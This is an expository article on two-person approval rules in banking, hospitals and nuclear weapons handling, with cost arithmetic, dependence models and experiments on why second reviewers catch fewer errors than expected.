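# Two-person approval rules for consequential decisions: when a fixed requirement beats discretion

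## What two-person rules are and what they are for

A two-person rule is a requirement that a decision or action takes effect only after a second person has checked or approved it. Banks commonly use one when a company instructs them to send a large sum abroad. One employee enters the amount and the accounts the money will leave and reach. A second employee compares the payment with the customer's instruction and either releases it or sends it back. Auditors often call this the four-eyes principle, and computer security specialists call it dual authorisation or two-person control. Hospitals have such rules for dangerous drugs, and armed forces have them for nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act contains one for certain biometric matches made by software.

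The employee who enters the payment is the first reviewer, and the one who releases it is the second reviewer. Similarly, a nurse who draws up a dose is the first reviewer, and the colleague who checks it is the second. The two reviewers can make two kinds of error. It is a wrong approval if they let through a payment to a fraudster, and a wrong refusal if the second reviewer sends back a genuine payment.

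A long delay can do the same harm as a refusal. In Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a consultant on human error recalls a hospital patient who went without food for more than a day because a new rule required an X-ray of her feeding tube before anyone used it, and the radiographers had gone home. The rule existed because staff at another hospital had pumped feed into a patient's lungs through a misplaced tube.

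### Forms of the rule

Launch control for nuclear missiles is the best-known case of two people acting at the same moment. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), describes how two officers must turn their keys simultaneously, in consoles too far apart for either to reach both locks. *Two-man rule*, an entry on the nuclear command reference site The President and the Bomb, notes that the layout of the room enforces the rule along with the regulations. The rule also covers maintenance work. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units marked out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task.

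In offices, two-person approval usually happens in sequence, with one person preparing a transaction and another releasing it. Anderson's example is the letter of guarantee, in which bank A promises to cover the loss if a loan from bank B goes bad. A crook who obtains such a letter corruptly can plunder the loan account, and nobody raises the alarm until the borrower defaults, because bank B supervises the account while bank A's money is at risk. Banks therefore do not want a single manager to be able to issue these letters. Software that enforces sequential approval must track every transaction that one manager has approved and that still needs a second manager's approval.

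Two people can also read the same evidence separately and compare their answers, as when two radiologists each examine the same breast X-ray. The nuclear industry has a related practice called independent verification. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a conference paper on checking in high-hazard industries, quotes a handbook that describes it as confirmation by someone separated "by time and distance" from the original action. Separate readings also need a rule for disagreements, under which either one objection stops the case or a third person decides.

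A required second opinion that is not binding is a borderline case of a two-person rule. For example, a hospital may require a surgeon to consult a colleague but still let the surgeon operate against the colleague's advice. This can help someone who has made a mistake and welcomes the correction, but it cannot stop someone determined to go ahead.

The names in everyday use do not follow these distinctions. Watson and Sides found that "double-checking" in health care can mean rechecking one's own work, going through it together with a colleague, or reviewing a colleague's work independently. They also found that people confuse checks that prevent an error with checks that reveal one already made. A check that reveals an error helps only if there is still time to correct it. A check made before a bank releases a payment leaves that time because the payment waits, whereas a supervisor who reads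 through yesterday's payments may find the same mistake after the money has gone.

All of these forms depend heavily on what the second reviewer knows beforehand. In an independent check, the second reviewer neither sees nor hears the first reviewer's answer, while in a primed check the first reviewer passes on information that can steer the second. Human Reliability gives the example of a nurse who holds out a syringe and asks a colleague to check that it is 5 mg of morphine. The colleague now knows what to expect on the label and is more likely to see it there. In an independent check, the colleague would read the prescription and the label and state what is written on them. The resulting problem is called dependence, the degree to which the second reviewer is more likely to err when the first has erred. Dependence can be high even between people in different rooms if one has sent the other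 the answer.

### Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties is closely related to two-person rules. It splits a process among several people without necessarily having more than one of them check the same thing. Anderson, who calls it functional separation, illustrates it with corporate purchasing. A line manager decides to buy something, a purchasing clerk raises the order, and a store clerk records the arrival of the goods. An accounts clerk then compares the invoice with the order and the stores receipt and raises a cheque, which the accounts manager signs. A manager who wants to pay an invented supplier will struggle to do it alone, since the goods will never arrive at the store. But nobody in the chain has to ask whether the company needed the goods or whether the manager chose the right model, so an honest misjudgement at the start can go unnoticed.

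Sources differ on how two-person rules relate to separation of duties. Open Measure's *4-Eyes Principle*, a dictionary entry for specialists in access management, classes the four-eyes principle as a type of segregation of duties. Anderson treats dual control and functional separation as two ways of achieving separation of duty. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists two-person approval and separation of duties as separate controls in its catalogue of security measures. Under its text on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, staff who administer access to a system should not, for example, also administer its audit. The practical test for a two-person rule is whether a second person must approve the same act. In the purchasing example nobody has to approve the manager's choice, so a study of how often second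 reviewers catch errors has little bearing on it.

### Two aims

Institutions adopt two-person rules to catch honest errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong vial, and to prevent misuse, such as theft or sabotage. The Air Force's 2013 instruction covers both purposes by requiring that a lone individual be unable to perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". NIST addresses the two purposes in separate entries. Its general entry on dual authorisation describes the measure as protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A second entry, *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, applies dual authorisation to changes to a computer system and requires both people to have the skill to judge whether a change is correct.

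A two-person rule can prevent deliberate misuse but fail to catch mistakes, or the reverse. Requiring two officers to turn keys stops one of them from launching without an order. It does little if both have received the same mistaken order, because turning a key requires only their consent, not a fresh look at the evidence. Hospitals can have the opposite problem. Asking whichever colleague is nearest to recalculate a dose is a reasonable way for a nurse to catch an arithmetic error, but a nurse who means to steal the drug can choose a friend as the checker or swap the syringe after the check.

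An institution that wants to prevent misuse has to control who pairs with whom and ensure that the approved act is the one carried out. Catching errors requires a second reviewer who understands the work and comes to it fresh. The Air Force instruction was strict on both counts, requiring each member of a pair to hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certificates could not form a pair, and a guard controlling the entrance did not count as the partner of someone inside. Few hospitals or payment offices would have the staff to follow such a rule. The two aims can also conflict, since rotating partners makes collusion harder but may bring in people who know the task less well.

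Not every risk calls for a second person's approval beforehand. Anderson describes internal control as a combination of prevention, detection and recovery. Bank cashiers can easily take cash, so banks count it every day before the cashiers go home, and the likelihood of being caught quickly deters theft. By contrast, banks detect a corrupt guarantee late and have difficulty recovering the loss, so dual control is worth the effort at the start.

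### Fixed requirement, risk-based requirement and discretion

An institution must decide which cases need a second person. A fixed requirement demands two people for every case of a named kind. Anderson reports that Swiss banks require two managers' signatures on almost everything. A US Air Force instruction requires at least two authorised people to be present at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule permits otherwise.

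A fixed requirement can have exceptions if the rule names them in advance. A 2013 US Air Force instruction, since replaced by *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), allowed deviations from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatened people or the security of a weapon. War exercises did not qualify. The instruction also treated the opportunity to tamper with a weapon as a violation, so units had to report any lone individual who could have done so, whether or not anyone had. Someone who entered a lavatory alone inside the zone where the rule applied committed no violation if the room gave no access to the weapon.

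One version of NIST's entry on dual authorisation, reproduced in *AC 3(2)* by the security software company Tenable, exempts cases where an immediate response is needed to protect public or environmental safety. In revision 5 of its catalogue, NIST only asks organisations to consider the risk that dual authorisation poses in such cases, and leaves them to write any exemption themselves.

Under a risk-based requirement, a second person is needed only when a case meets a stated threshold or trigger. The threshold is usually an amount of money. Open Measure quotes the management scholar Martin Hiebl, who observed in 2015 that firms often define the "crucial" decisions needing two people as those above a certain amount of capital. Other triggers could be a new payee, an unusual dose or a warning from software. A rule for all transfers above a million euros is fixed for those transfers, but a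 person or program has to sort the cases first, and a case sorted wrongly never reaches the second reviewer.

Under discretion, the person in charge decides whether a second check is needed. Even on wards with a double-checking policy, a consultant at Human Reliability saw nurses adjust their effort to the risk they perceived, checking more closely when a colleague was new or a drug was potent. He thought the instinct was sound but that nurses sometimes misjudged the risk. Saline, for example, looks harmless, but people confuse it with other drugs. Discretion takes the least time, but it relies on the first reviewer to notice when they might be wrong.

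### A short history

Accounts of shared control begin with the storehouses of the ancient Middle East. Clay tokens sealed in a clay envelope recorded what each farmer had deposited; one such envelope from Uruk, in present-day Iraq, dates from about 3300 BC. When a farmer wanted the goods back, the keeper broke the seal in front of a witness. Anderson suggests that this may be the oldest known security protocol. Double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two books, appears in the records of Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo, and the first printed treatment dates from 1494. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the two books, so most frauds needed two people. In 1987 the computer scientist Dave Clark and the accountant Dave Wilson turned these practices into a formal model for computer systems. Their model requires an "appropriate" separation of duties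 but doesn't define one, and Anderson found hardly any systematic discussion in the accounting literature of how to design internal controls.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, noted that the four-eyes principle was among the most prominent recommendations against corruption, but that he could find neither a theoretical analysis of its effectiveness nor traceable empirical support for it. In his experiment, pairs of players acting as officials completed corrupt deals more often than single players did.

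American nuclear forces adopted the two-person rule in the late 1950s. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history of weapon safety by an engineer who took part in it, gives much of the credit to an Air Force study group formed in 1957. One early member, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, saw that hardware alone could not deliver the very high level of safety required, and that crew discipline had to count as part of the system. In January 1958 the group reviewed a new missile warhead and recorded a warning that anyone who knew the circuits could set off a full-scale detonation with a little equipment and time. In 1959 Strategic Air Command's bombers began to receive a switch that a second crew member had to use to confirm the intention to release a bomb.

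The political scientist Fred Iklé was working on the same danger at RAND, then an Air Force think tank. A summary of Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, mentions locks on the weapons and sensors to prevent unauthorised firing. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), a blog post, quotes a much later recollection in which Iklé wrote that he had also recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls, and that General Curtis LeMay had every recommendation carried out. Iklé had a stake in this account, but it fits Stevens's, and both date the change to the same few years.

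According to these two men, the argument for the rule came from working out what one person could do to a weapon, and no one compared single operators with pairs. A Sandia engineer who reviewed earlier weapon accidents at about that time complained of a lack of data. That gap is tolerable for preventing misuse, because a lone officer can't operate two locks placed far apart. But reasoning about locks can't establish whether a second technician notices the first one's mistake.

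The start of double-checking in hospitals is harder to date, but hospitals too adopted the practice before there was good evidence for it. Watson and Sides report that a 2012 review by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara found too little evidence to support or refute double-checking medicines, and called for clinical trials. Watson and Sides also looked for studies of how well checks work in the nuclear and energy industries, and found none. They write that organisations often add a check as a reflex after something has gone wrong, without first asking how the check itself might fail.

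## How much error a second approval removes, and what it wrongly blocks

A second reviewer can only catch errors that the first let through, but must look at everything the first approved. Most of those cases are sound, and the second reviewer will wrongly refuse some of them. Requiring two approvals is worthwhile only if the errors it stops would have done more harm than the extra checks and mistaken refusals. The comparison takes only simple algebra.

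### The cost condition

Suppose a share p of all cases should be refused. The first reviewer approves such a case with probability b, and refuses a case that should be approved with probability a. With one reviewer, wrong approvals are p·b of all cases and wrong refusals are (1−p)·a.

A second reviewer, who sees only the cases that the first has approved, passes a wrong case with probability b′ and refuses a right one with probability a′. These probabilities may differ from those for unscreened cases, since every wrong case that reaches the second reviewer has already got past the first. Wrong approvals fall by p·b·(1−b′), from p·b to p·b·b′. Wrong refusals rise by (1−p)·(1−a)·a′, the share of all cases that are right, approved by the first reviewer and refused by the second.

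Let L be the loss from a wrong approval, R the loss from a wrong refusal and c the cost of one check. A second approval pays when

p·b·(1−b′)·L > (1−p)·(1−a)·a′·R + c·[p·b + (1−p)·(1−a)]

The left side is the loss the second reviewer prevents. The right side is the loss from extra wrong refusals plus the cost of the checks. The square bracket is the share of cases the first reviewer approves.

The case for a second reviewer is weaker when the first is careful or errors are rare. Halving b halves the left side but barely changes the right, because nearly all the cases the second reviewer checks are sound anyway. But a first reviewer who sends the company's money to their own account will approve the payment every time, so b equals 1 for such fraud and only the second reviewer can stop it.

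If a bank can usually recall a misdirected payment, L is only the amount it fails to recover, plus the effort of trying to recover it. R includes the harm done while someone sorts out a mistaken refusal. If every case has to wait for a second reviewer, c includes the harm from that delay.

The condition also assumes that the second reviewer acts in time. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the example of a technician who tests a backup generator every Monday. One time in 100 the technician forgets to put it back in service, and one time in ten an inspector who checks immediately afterwards fails to notice. On average, this error leaves the generator out of service 0.1% of the time. A further check four days later, which misses only 5% of errors, reduces the figure to about 0.06%. The late check finds nearly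 every remaining error but removes less than half of the lost time, because the generator has already been out of service for four days.

### An illustration with 10,000 payments

The figures in this example are invented. A company makes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. The first reviewer passes a wrong payment with probability 0.2 and refuses a good one with probability 0.01. So the first reviewer passes 20 wrong payments and refuses 99 of the 9,900 good ones.

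The other 9,821 payments go to a second reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes we assume for now are independent of the first reviewer's. The second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 wrong payments and approves the other 4, but also refuses 98 good payments. That brings the wrong refusals to 197, about twice as many as with one reviewer.

If a wrong refusal costs €50 and a check costs €5, the extra refusals cost about €4,900 and the checks about €49,100. Stopping 16 wrong payments therefore costs roughly €54,000, or €3,375 each. The second approval pays for itself if the average wrong payment costs the company more than €3,375.

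Checking accounts for about nine tenths of the expense, so the break-even loss depends heavily on how long a check takes. At €1 per check, it falls to about €920. It also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 10,000 payments were wrong, the second reviewer would do almost the same work to stop one or two errors, and the break-even loss would rise to about €34,000.

About six in seven of the second reviewer's objections are mistaken, even though this reviewer misjudges only 1% of good payments. Only about one in 490 payments that reach the second reviewer is wrong, so 98 of the 114 refused payments are good. A first reviewer who sees mostly false alarms has some reason to take the next objection lightly.

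### Requiring both approvals or only one

A company could instead use a second reviewer to rescue good payments that the first has refused. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared the two arrangements in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. In their model, two people judge projects, some good and some bad, and tell each other only their verdicts. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a "polyarchy", either person can accept a project, so the second looks at those the first has rejected.

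If two people each independently accept a project of a given kind with probability q, a hierarchy, which requires both to accept, approves it with probability q². A polyarchy, which requires only one to accept, approves it with probability q(2−q), which is larger whenever q lies between 0 and 1. This holds for both good and bad projects, so a hierarchy approves fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

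Written with the letters used above, the result is that requiring both approvals does better than accepting either one when

p·b·(1−b)·L > (1−p)·a·(1−a)·R

Sah and Stiglitz explain when to require both approvals by imagining that both people review every project at once. The choice between requiring one approval and requiring both then matters only when the reviewers disagree. The organisation should reject these split projects if their average value is negative, given how often good and bad projects divide the reviewers, and accept them if it is positive. Requiring both approvals thus makes more sense when bad projects are common or when they do great harm compared with the benefit of good ones.

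If the total loss from passing every wrong case would equal the total loss from refusing every right one, the choice between one approval and two depends only on the reviewers' error rates. Requiring both approvals is then better if a single reviewer is more likely to pass a wrong case than to refuse a right one. It is worse if the reverse is true, as in an institution whose reviewers are already too strict.

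This is the earlier cost condition for the case where checks are free and the two reviewers are independent and equally good. In that case, one of the two arrangements (requiring both approvals or accepting either one) beats a single reviewer, and the other does worse by exactly the same amount. In the payments example, the company should require both approvals if a wrong payment would lose it more than about €306, and accept either one if the loss would be smaller.

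If each check costs €5, a single reviewer is best when a wrong payment costs between about €250 and €3,375. Letting either person approve is better only below that range, and requiring both to approve is better only above it. Letting either approve adds few checks, because the second reviewer looks only at the 179 payments the first refused.

A third possibility is a majority of three, in which two people review every payment and a third person decides when they disagree. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that all reviewers have the same error rates and err independently.

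| Arrangement | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Checks beyond the first reviewer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 99 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 4 | 197 | 9,821 |
| Either may approve | 36 | 1 | 179 |
| Two of three must approve | 10 | 3 | 10,228 |

The majority rule reduces both kinds of error, but in this example it is never the best choice, whatever a wrong payment costs, because wrongly refusing a good payment costs only €50. If a wrong refusal cost €500, the majority rule would be best when a wrong payment cost between about €2,000 and €14,800. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses the choice more generally, including the best size for a committee and how many of its members should have to agree.

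In their 1985 article, Sah and Stiglitz also showed that enough layers of reviewers, with some layers requiring every reviewer's approval and others only one, can screen out almost all errors. Each reviewer can be quite poor, as long as they do better than chance. The only obstacle is the cost of reviewing. But the formulas multiply the reviewers' probabilities of error together, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

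### When the second reviewer repeats the first one's errors

Engineers make the same calculation for backup equipment. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators judge the reliability of aircraft and other complex machines, gives the standard arithmetic. If a component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two independent ones have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, so on paper the spare makes the system 10,000 times more reliable.

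The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996 is one of his examples of how this can go wrong. The guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup. The backup ran the same software and shut down milliseconds later for the same reason, and the rocket broke up soon afterwards. The backup might have helped if the first computer's hardware had failed, but it gave no protection against a fault in the software they shared.

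People rarely copy each other so exactly. For the cases in between, Swain and Guttmann devised a five-level scale of dependence as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Yang and Park restate the formulas from the final 1983 edition of the THERP handbook in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (2026). In the table, b is the second reviewer's probability of missing an error when working independently. The last two columns apply the formulas to the payments example.

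| Level of dependence | Probability b′ that the second reviewer also misses the error | Wrong payments left out of 20 | Loss per wrong payment above which the second approval pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | b | 4 | €3,375 |
| Low | (1+19b)/20 | 4.8 | €3,550 |
| Moderate | (1+6b)/7 | 6.3 | €3,940 |
| High | (1+b)/2 | 12 | €6,750 |
| Complete | 1 | 20 | never |

Each formula is a weighted average of a 100% error rate and the second reviewer's usual error rate. At low dependence, it is as if the second reviewer copied the first in one case out of 20 and worked independently in the other 19. The share of copied cases rises to one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence.

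Even a small amount of copying limits what the second reviewer can achieve. Under low dependence, a second reviewer who never erred when working alone would still let through a twentieth of the first reviewer's errors, so the second check can reduce wrong approvals at most twentyfold. The limit is sevenfold under moderate dependence and twofold under high dependence. Dependence reduces the calculated benefit most when the people are careful or the machines reliable. In the payments example, low dependence hardly matters because the reviewer already misses a fifth of all errors. But if Downer's two components had low dependence, the spare would improve reliability about twentyfold instead of ten-thousandfold.

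The break-even loss of €6,750 for high dependence is slightly too high, because a second reviewer inclined to agree with the first should also refuse fewer of the good payments the first approved. If those refusals fell by half, the break-even loss would be about €6,440. The difference is small because the company still pays for 9,821 checks.

### How far the formulas rest on data

The weights in the formulas come from judgement. In the 1980 draft of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann explained that they had set the intermediate levels to give "believable answers" for the error rates usual in nuclear plants. They considered a scale that put low, moderate and high dependence about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from independence to certain failure, but rejected it because the step from zero to low dependence was much too large. For two tasks that each fail once in 100 attempts,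 that step would have raised the chance of both failing from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave such low probabilities that analysts would often have underestimated human error.

They told analysts to use real data instead of the formulas wherever it existed, and wrote of their own numbers that "we hope that others will verify our speculations". An analyst unsure between two levels of dependence was to choose the higher one, to avoid underestimating the chance of a double failure. Analysts were also to reconsider the level of dependence if they got a very low estimate for two people missing the same error. They called full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual", and thought complete dependence between two people was also unusual, but less so.

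Swain and Guttmann developed the formulas mainly for one person doing several tasks in a row, such as an operator who forgets one valve and then forgets the next. They applied the same levels of dependence to one person checking another, but they considered only positive dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely. None of the five formulas covers a second reviewer who might look harder for errors than usual because the first reviewer is a rival.

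More than four decades later, Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the weights, which analysts were still using unchanged. They made a preliminary attempt to estimate dependence from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. For a pair of steps, they counted how often students who failed the first also failed the second, then calculated the weight on certain failure that would produce that rate. Their eight examples gave weights between 20% and 100%, all above the 14.3% that the handbook uses for moderate dependence.

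This is weak evidence that the handbook's weights are too low. Each example rests on 12 to 16 trials, and only one or two students in each failed both steps. Yang and Park also had to assume how often a student would fail the second step if the first had no influence, and they used a general figure of 1 in 1,000. The students failed far more often than that. In one pair of steps, those who failed the first failed the second 53% of the time, which gave a weight of 53%. But about a third of all the students failed that second step, and with a third as the base rate, the same formula gives a weight of about 30%. Yang and Park avoided the observed rate because it already includes some effect of earlier mistakes, so the right weight may lie between 30% and 53%. The same student also performed both steps, so the experiment can't show how often a colleague would have noticed the mistake.

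Analysts using a newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, trace how a first failure changes the context of later actions and identify the kinds of mental error that become more likely. This may give them better reasons for their estimates, but Yang and Park say the field still relies on the old equations.

### Using the condition without a reliable figure for dependence

An institution can often decide whether to require a second approval without knowing exactly how dependent the two reviewers are. If a wrong payment in the example costs €10,000, the second approval saves more than it costs as long as the second reviewer misses no more than about 73% of the errors that reach them. This holds at every level of dependence in the table except complete dependence. At €5,000 the limit is about 46%, so the second approval is worth its cost under moderate dependence but not under high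 dependence. At €2,000 it costs more than it saves even if the two reviewers are fully independent.

Where the answer is close, the institution has to measure how dependent the two reviewers are. Swain and Guttmann preferred to count how often the second person fails after the first has failed. Downer describes an equivalent approach for machines, which is to test two components together and record how often both fail. For payments, a company could plant known errors among the genuine cases and count how many get past both reviewers. It would need quite a lot of them. If 20 errors reach the second reviewer, the expected number that get through is 4 if the reviewers are independent and about 6 if they are moderately dependent. But an independent reviewer would let 6 or more through about one time in five, so a single trial of this size could not distinguish moderate dependence from independence.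 High dependence would be much easier to recognise, since 12 errors would be expected to get through.

The company should also measure the first reviewer's errors before and after introducing the rule, because the calculations so far assume that this reviewer works just as carefully when someone else will check the result. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) pointed out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation's structure affects the errors individuals make as well as how those errors combine.

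Suppose the first reviewer becomes a little less careful and passes 30 wrong payments instead of 20. A second reviewer who misses 60% of them, the rate under high dependence, lets 18 through. That is only two fewer than the first reviewer originally let through alone, and preventing each of those two costs the company about €27,000 in checks and refusals. If the first reviewer passes 34, about 20 get through, and the company is paying for a second approval that no longer reduces errors. If the first reviewer passes any more than that, two reviewers do worse than one, which Watson and Sides say has happened in practice because of dependence.

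## Why a second reviewer catches less than expected

If two inspectors each find 70% of faulty parts and their mistakes are independent, together they should find 91%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses this example and warns that people who know a colleague is doing the same job can rarely count as independent. They may rely on the same misleading document, or one may hear the other's answer first. Either may also check less carefully because someone else is checking too.

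### Relying on the same misleading information

Two reviewers can work separately and carefully and still make the same mistake if both rely on a false document. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails a company new bank details. The first reviewer copies the details into a payment, and the second compares the payment with the email and finds that they match. A third reviewer using the same email would also find that they match. To catch the fraud, someone has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

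### Hearing the first answer

Seeing the first reviewer's answer can mislead the second reviewer even when the evidence is sound. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping the two checks separate helps. Their 198 participants worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. Participants also did better when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Interruptions made no clear difference. Since everyone worked in pairs, the experiment doesn't show how much either kind of check adds to one person's work.

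Independent checks seem to be rare in practice. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of hospital research, cites observations in which nurses did over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Office software can also make checks less independent. If the approval screen shows the amount the first reviewer typed, the second reviewer sees it before looking at the customer's instruction. Making the second reviewer type the amount from the instruction would avoid this, but it means doing the work twice.

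### Working less hard because someone else is there

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because someone else shares it. Cymek cites experiments in which people clapped more quietly, or pulled a rope less hard, when they were with others than when they were alone. People loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own work only repeats the partner's. A second approval often meets all these conditions. But people can also work harder with a partner, for example to outdo the partner or to make up for a weak one.

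Cymek and Manzey (2022) looked for loafing in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did three tasks at once, including quality control, which they did either alone or as one of two people checking in sequence. In one experiment, the second person did not see the first person's results, and neither loafed. In another, second reviewers saw the ratings of a partner who made almost no mistakes. They checked substantially less and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone, and they didn't put the effort they saved into the task they alone were responsible for. The first reviewers, who knew a colleague would see their ratings, did not loaf. Even with the loafing, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

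Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the same happens when people have only one task. Participants searched blurred images that imitated breast X-rays for the letter E, using the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time. Everyone saw the same 320 images, which contained 36 targets. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In the first experiment, with 60 people, inspectors did not see their partner's results. In the second, with 57, second inspectors saw marks that they thought the first inspector had made, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks correctly identified every target in the first three quarters of the images and then stopped, which left nine unmarked targets in the last quarter.

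| Measure | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results hidden: targets found out of 9 (average per quarter) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Results visible: targets found out of 9 (last quarter) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Results visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Results visible: false marks in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

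When the results were hidden, Cymek found no loafing by either inspector. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. First inspectors found about 50% and second inspectors about 46%, so if their misses were independent, a pair should have found about 73%. The actual figure is close to this because the two people could not influence each other. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. The experiment therefore shows only that people did not do visibly worse when they believed they had a partner.

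Second inspectors who saw marks spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors and made far fewer false marks. But they did not spend significantly less time or find significantly fewer targets than people working alone, so Cymek did not count this as loafing. Part of the time gap arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. First inspectors may have taken longer because they expected a colleague to see their work.

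With about 20 people in each group, these experiments could reliably detect only large differences, so they could easily have missed a moderate amount of loafing. Pairs did about equally well whether or not the results were visible, but this is weak evidence that showing the first answer is harmless, because the second inspectors saw scripted marks instead of a real partner's. The scripted marks were never wrong, so nobody could have approved a mistaken one.

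Cymek suspects that loafing was much stronger in the chemical plant because people there had other tasks. If so, a manager who approves payments between other duties is more likely to loaf than an employee whose only job is to check them.

Reviewers can also pay less attention without visibly reducing their effort. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people inspected circuit boards either alone or after a robot. Those who followed the robot searched as much of each board, and for as long, as those working alone. But on average they found only 3.3 of the five defects the robot had missed, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. A company that measures only how long its second reviewers spend on each case would miss such a difference.

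Research on industrial components suggests that second reviewers respond to how well the first reviewer actually did. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied 84 people who knew how to look for flaws in a part without damaging it, three quarters of them trainees. They searched ultrasonic images from real inspections of a copper component and measured any flaw above a set threshold. In one experiment, people who believed someone else would inspect the same images afterwards worked as hard as people who thought they were the only inspector.

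In Bertović's other experiment, all participants checked a colleague's work, and some were told that the colleague was highly experienced. Bertović expected this to make them less careful, but reports that they performed better. Cymek, summarising the same experiment, reports no difference in the number of flaws found. Either way, the praise did not make them less careful. The colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, so participants could see that their own work was needed.

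An experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), which Cymek also describes, fits this explanation. People who checked a document after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable reviewer did not. A second reviewer may therefore be least alert when the first is excellent, which makes the first reviewer's occasional mistakes more likely to get through.

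### Deferring to a senior colleague

A junior reviewer may notice a mistake and still approve it because a senior colleague made it. This differs from loafing because the junior may have checked thoroughly. The evidence for it is thinner, though, and comes largely from interviews. Cymek cites interview research on the double-checking of medicines that found a tendency to defer to authority.

Bertović's experiment with the highly experienced colleague is some evidence against deference, but it left out much of what makes people defer. The participants sat at a screen and did not have to contradict anyone in person. A nurse who questions a consultant's dose, or a clerk who sends back a director's payment, may have to work with that person for years. Hiding the senior's answer helps only if the junior has to record a decision before learning it. Otherwise the junior can still change a correct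 answer when the two compare notes.

### Approving as a matter of routine

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It matters in baggage screening and in breast screening, where only three to five cases in 1,000 are cancers. In Cymek's first experiment, people working alone uncovered about 89% of the image area but found only 40% of the targets. Rarity may not explain all of these misses, because a frame that changed colour also prompted participants to hurry.

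A second reviewer sees even fewer errors than the first. In the payments example, about one in 490 of the payments the second reviewer sees has an error, compared with one in 100 for the first. Because errors are rarer, the second reviewer may miss a larger share of them, even if the two people are equally able and never speak to each other.

Reviewers also gain little from reading each payment. A second reviewer who released all 9,821 payments unread would be right 99.8% of the time. The company would lose the whole benefit of the second review, but its records would still show two approvals for every payment.

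### Sagan's argument about extra guards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued that adding guards at nuclear facilities could reduce security. He was responding to experts who had called for more guards in testimony to the US Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each new guard might be an insider working for the attackers, and one insider could defeat the whole force. Guards might also shirk because they expect others to act, and an organisation that feels better protected may become overconfident and take greater risks.

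To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If each added guard instead lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, large forces do much better. The table shows both versions, assuming that one effective guard is enough to stop an attack.

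| Guards | No shirking | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each added guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | over 99% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | over 99% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, the second guard is worth having. Shirking removes about half of the expected gain, and the force becomes weaker only when a third guard joins. The second guard would add nothing only if having a colleague reduced each guard's effectiveness from 75% to 50%. Shirking is therefore a stronger argument against adding a fourth or fifth approval than against requiring two.

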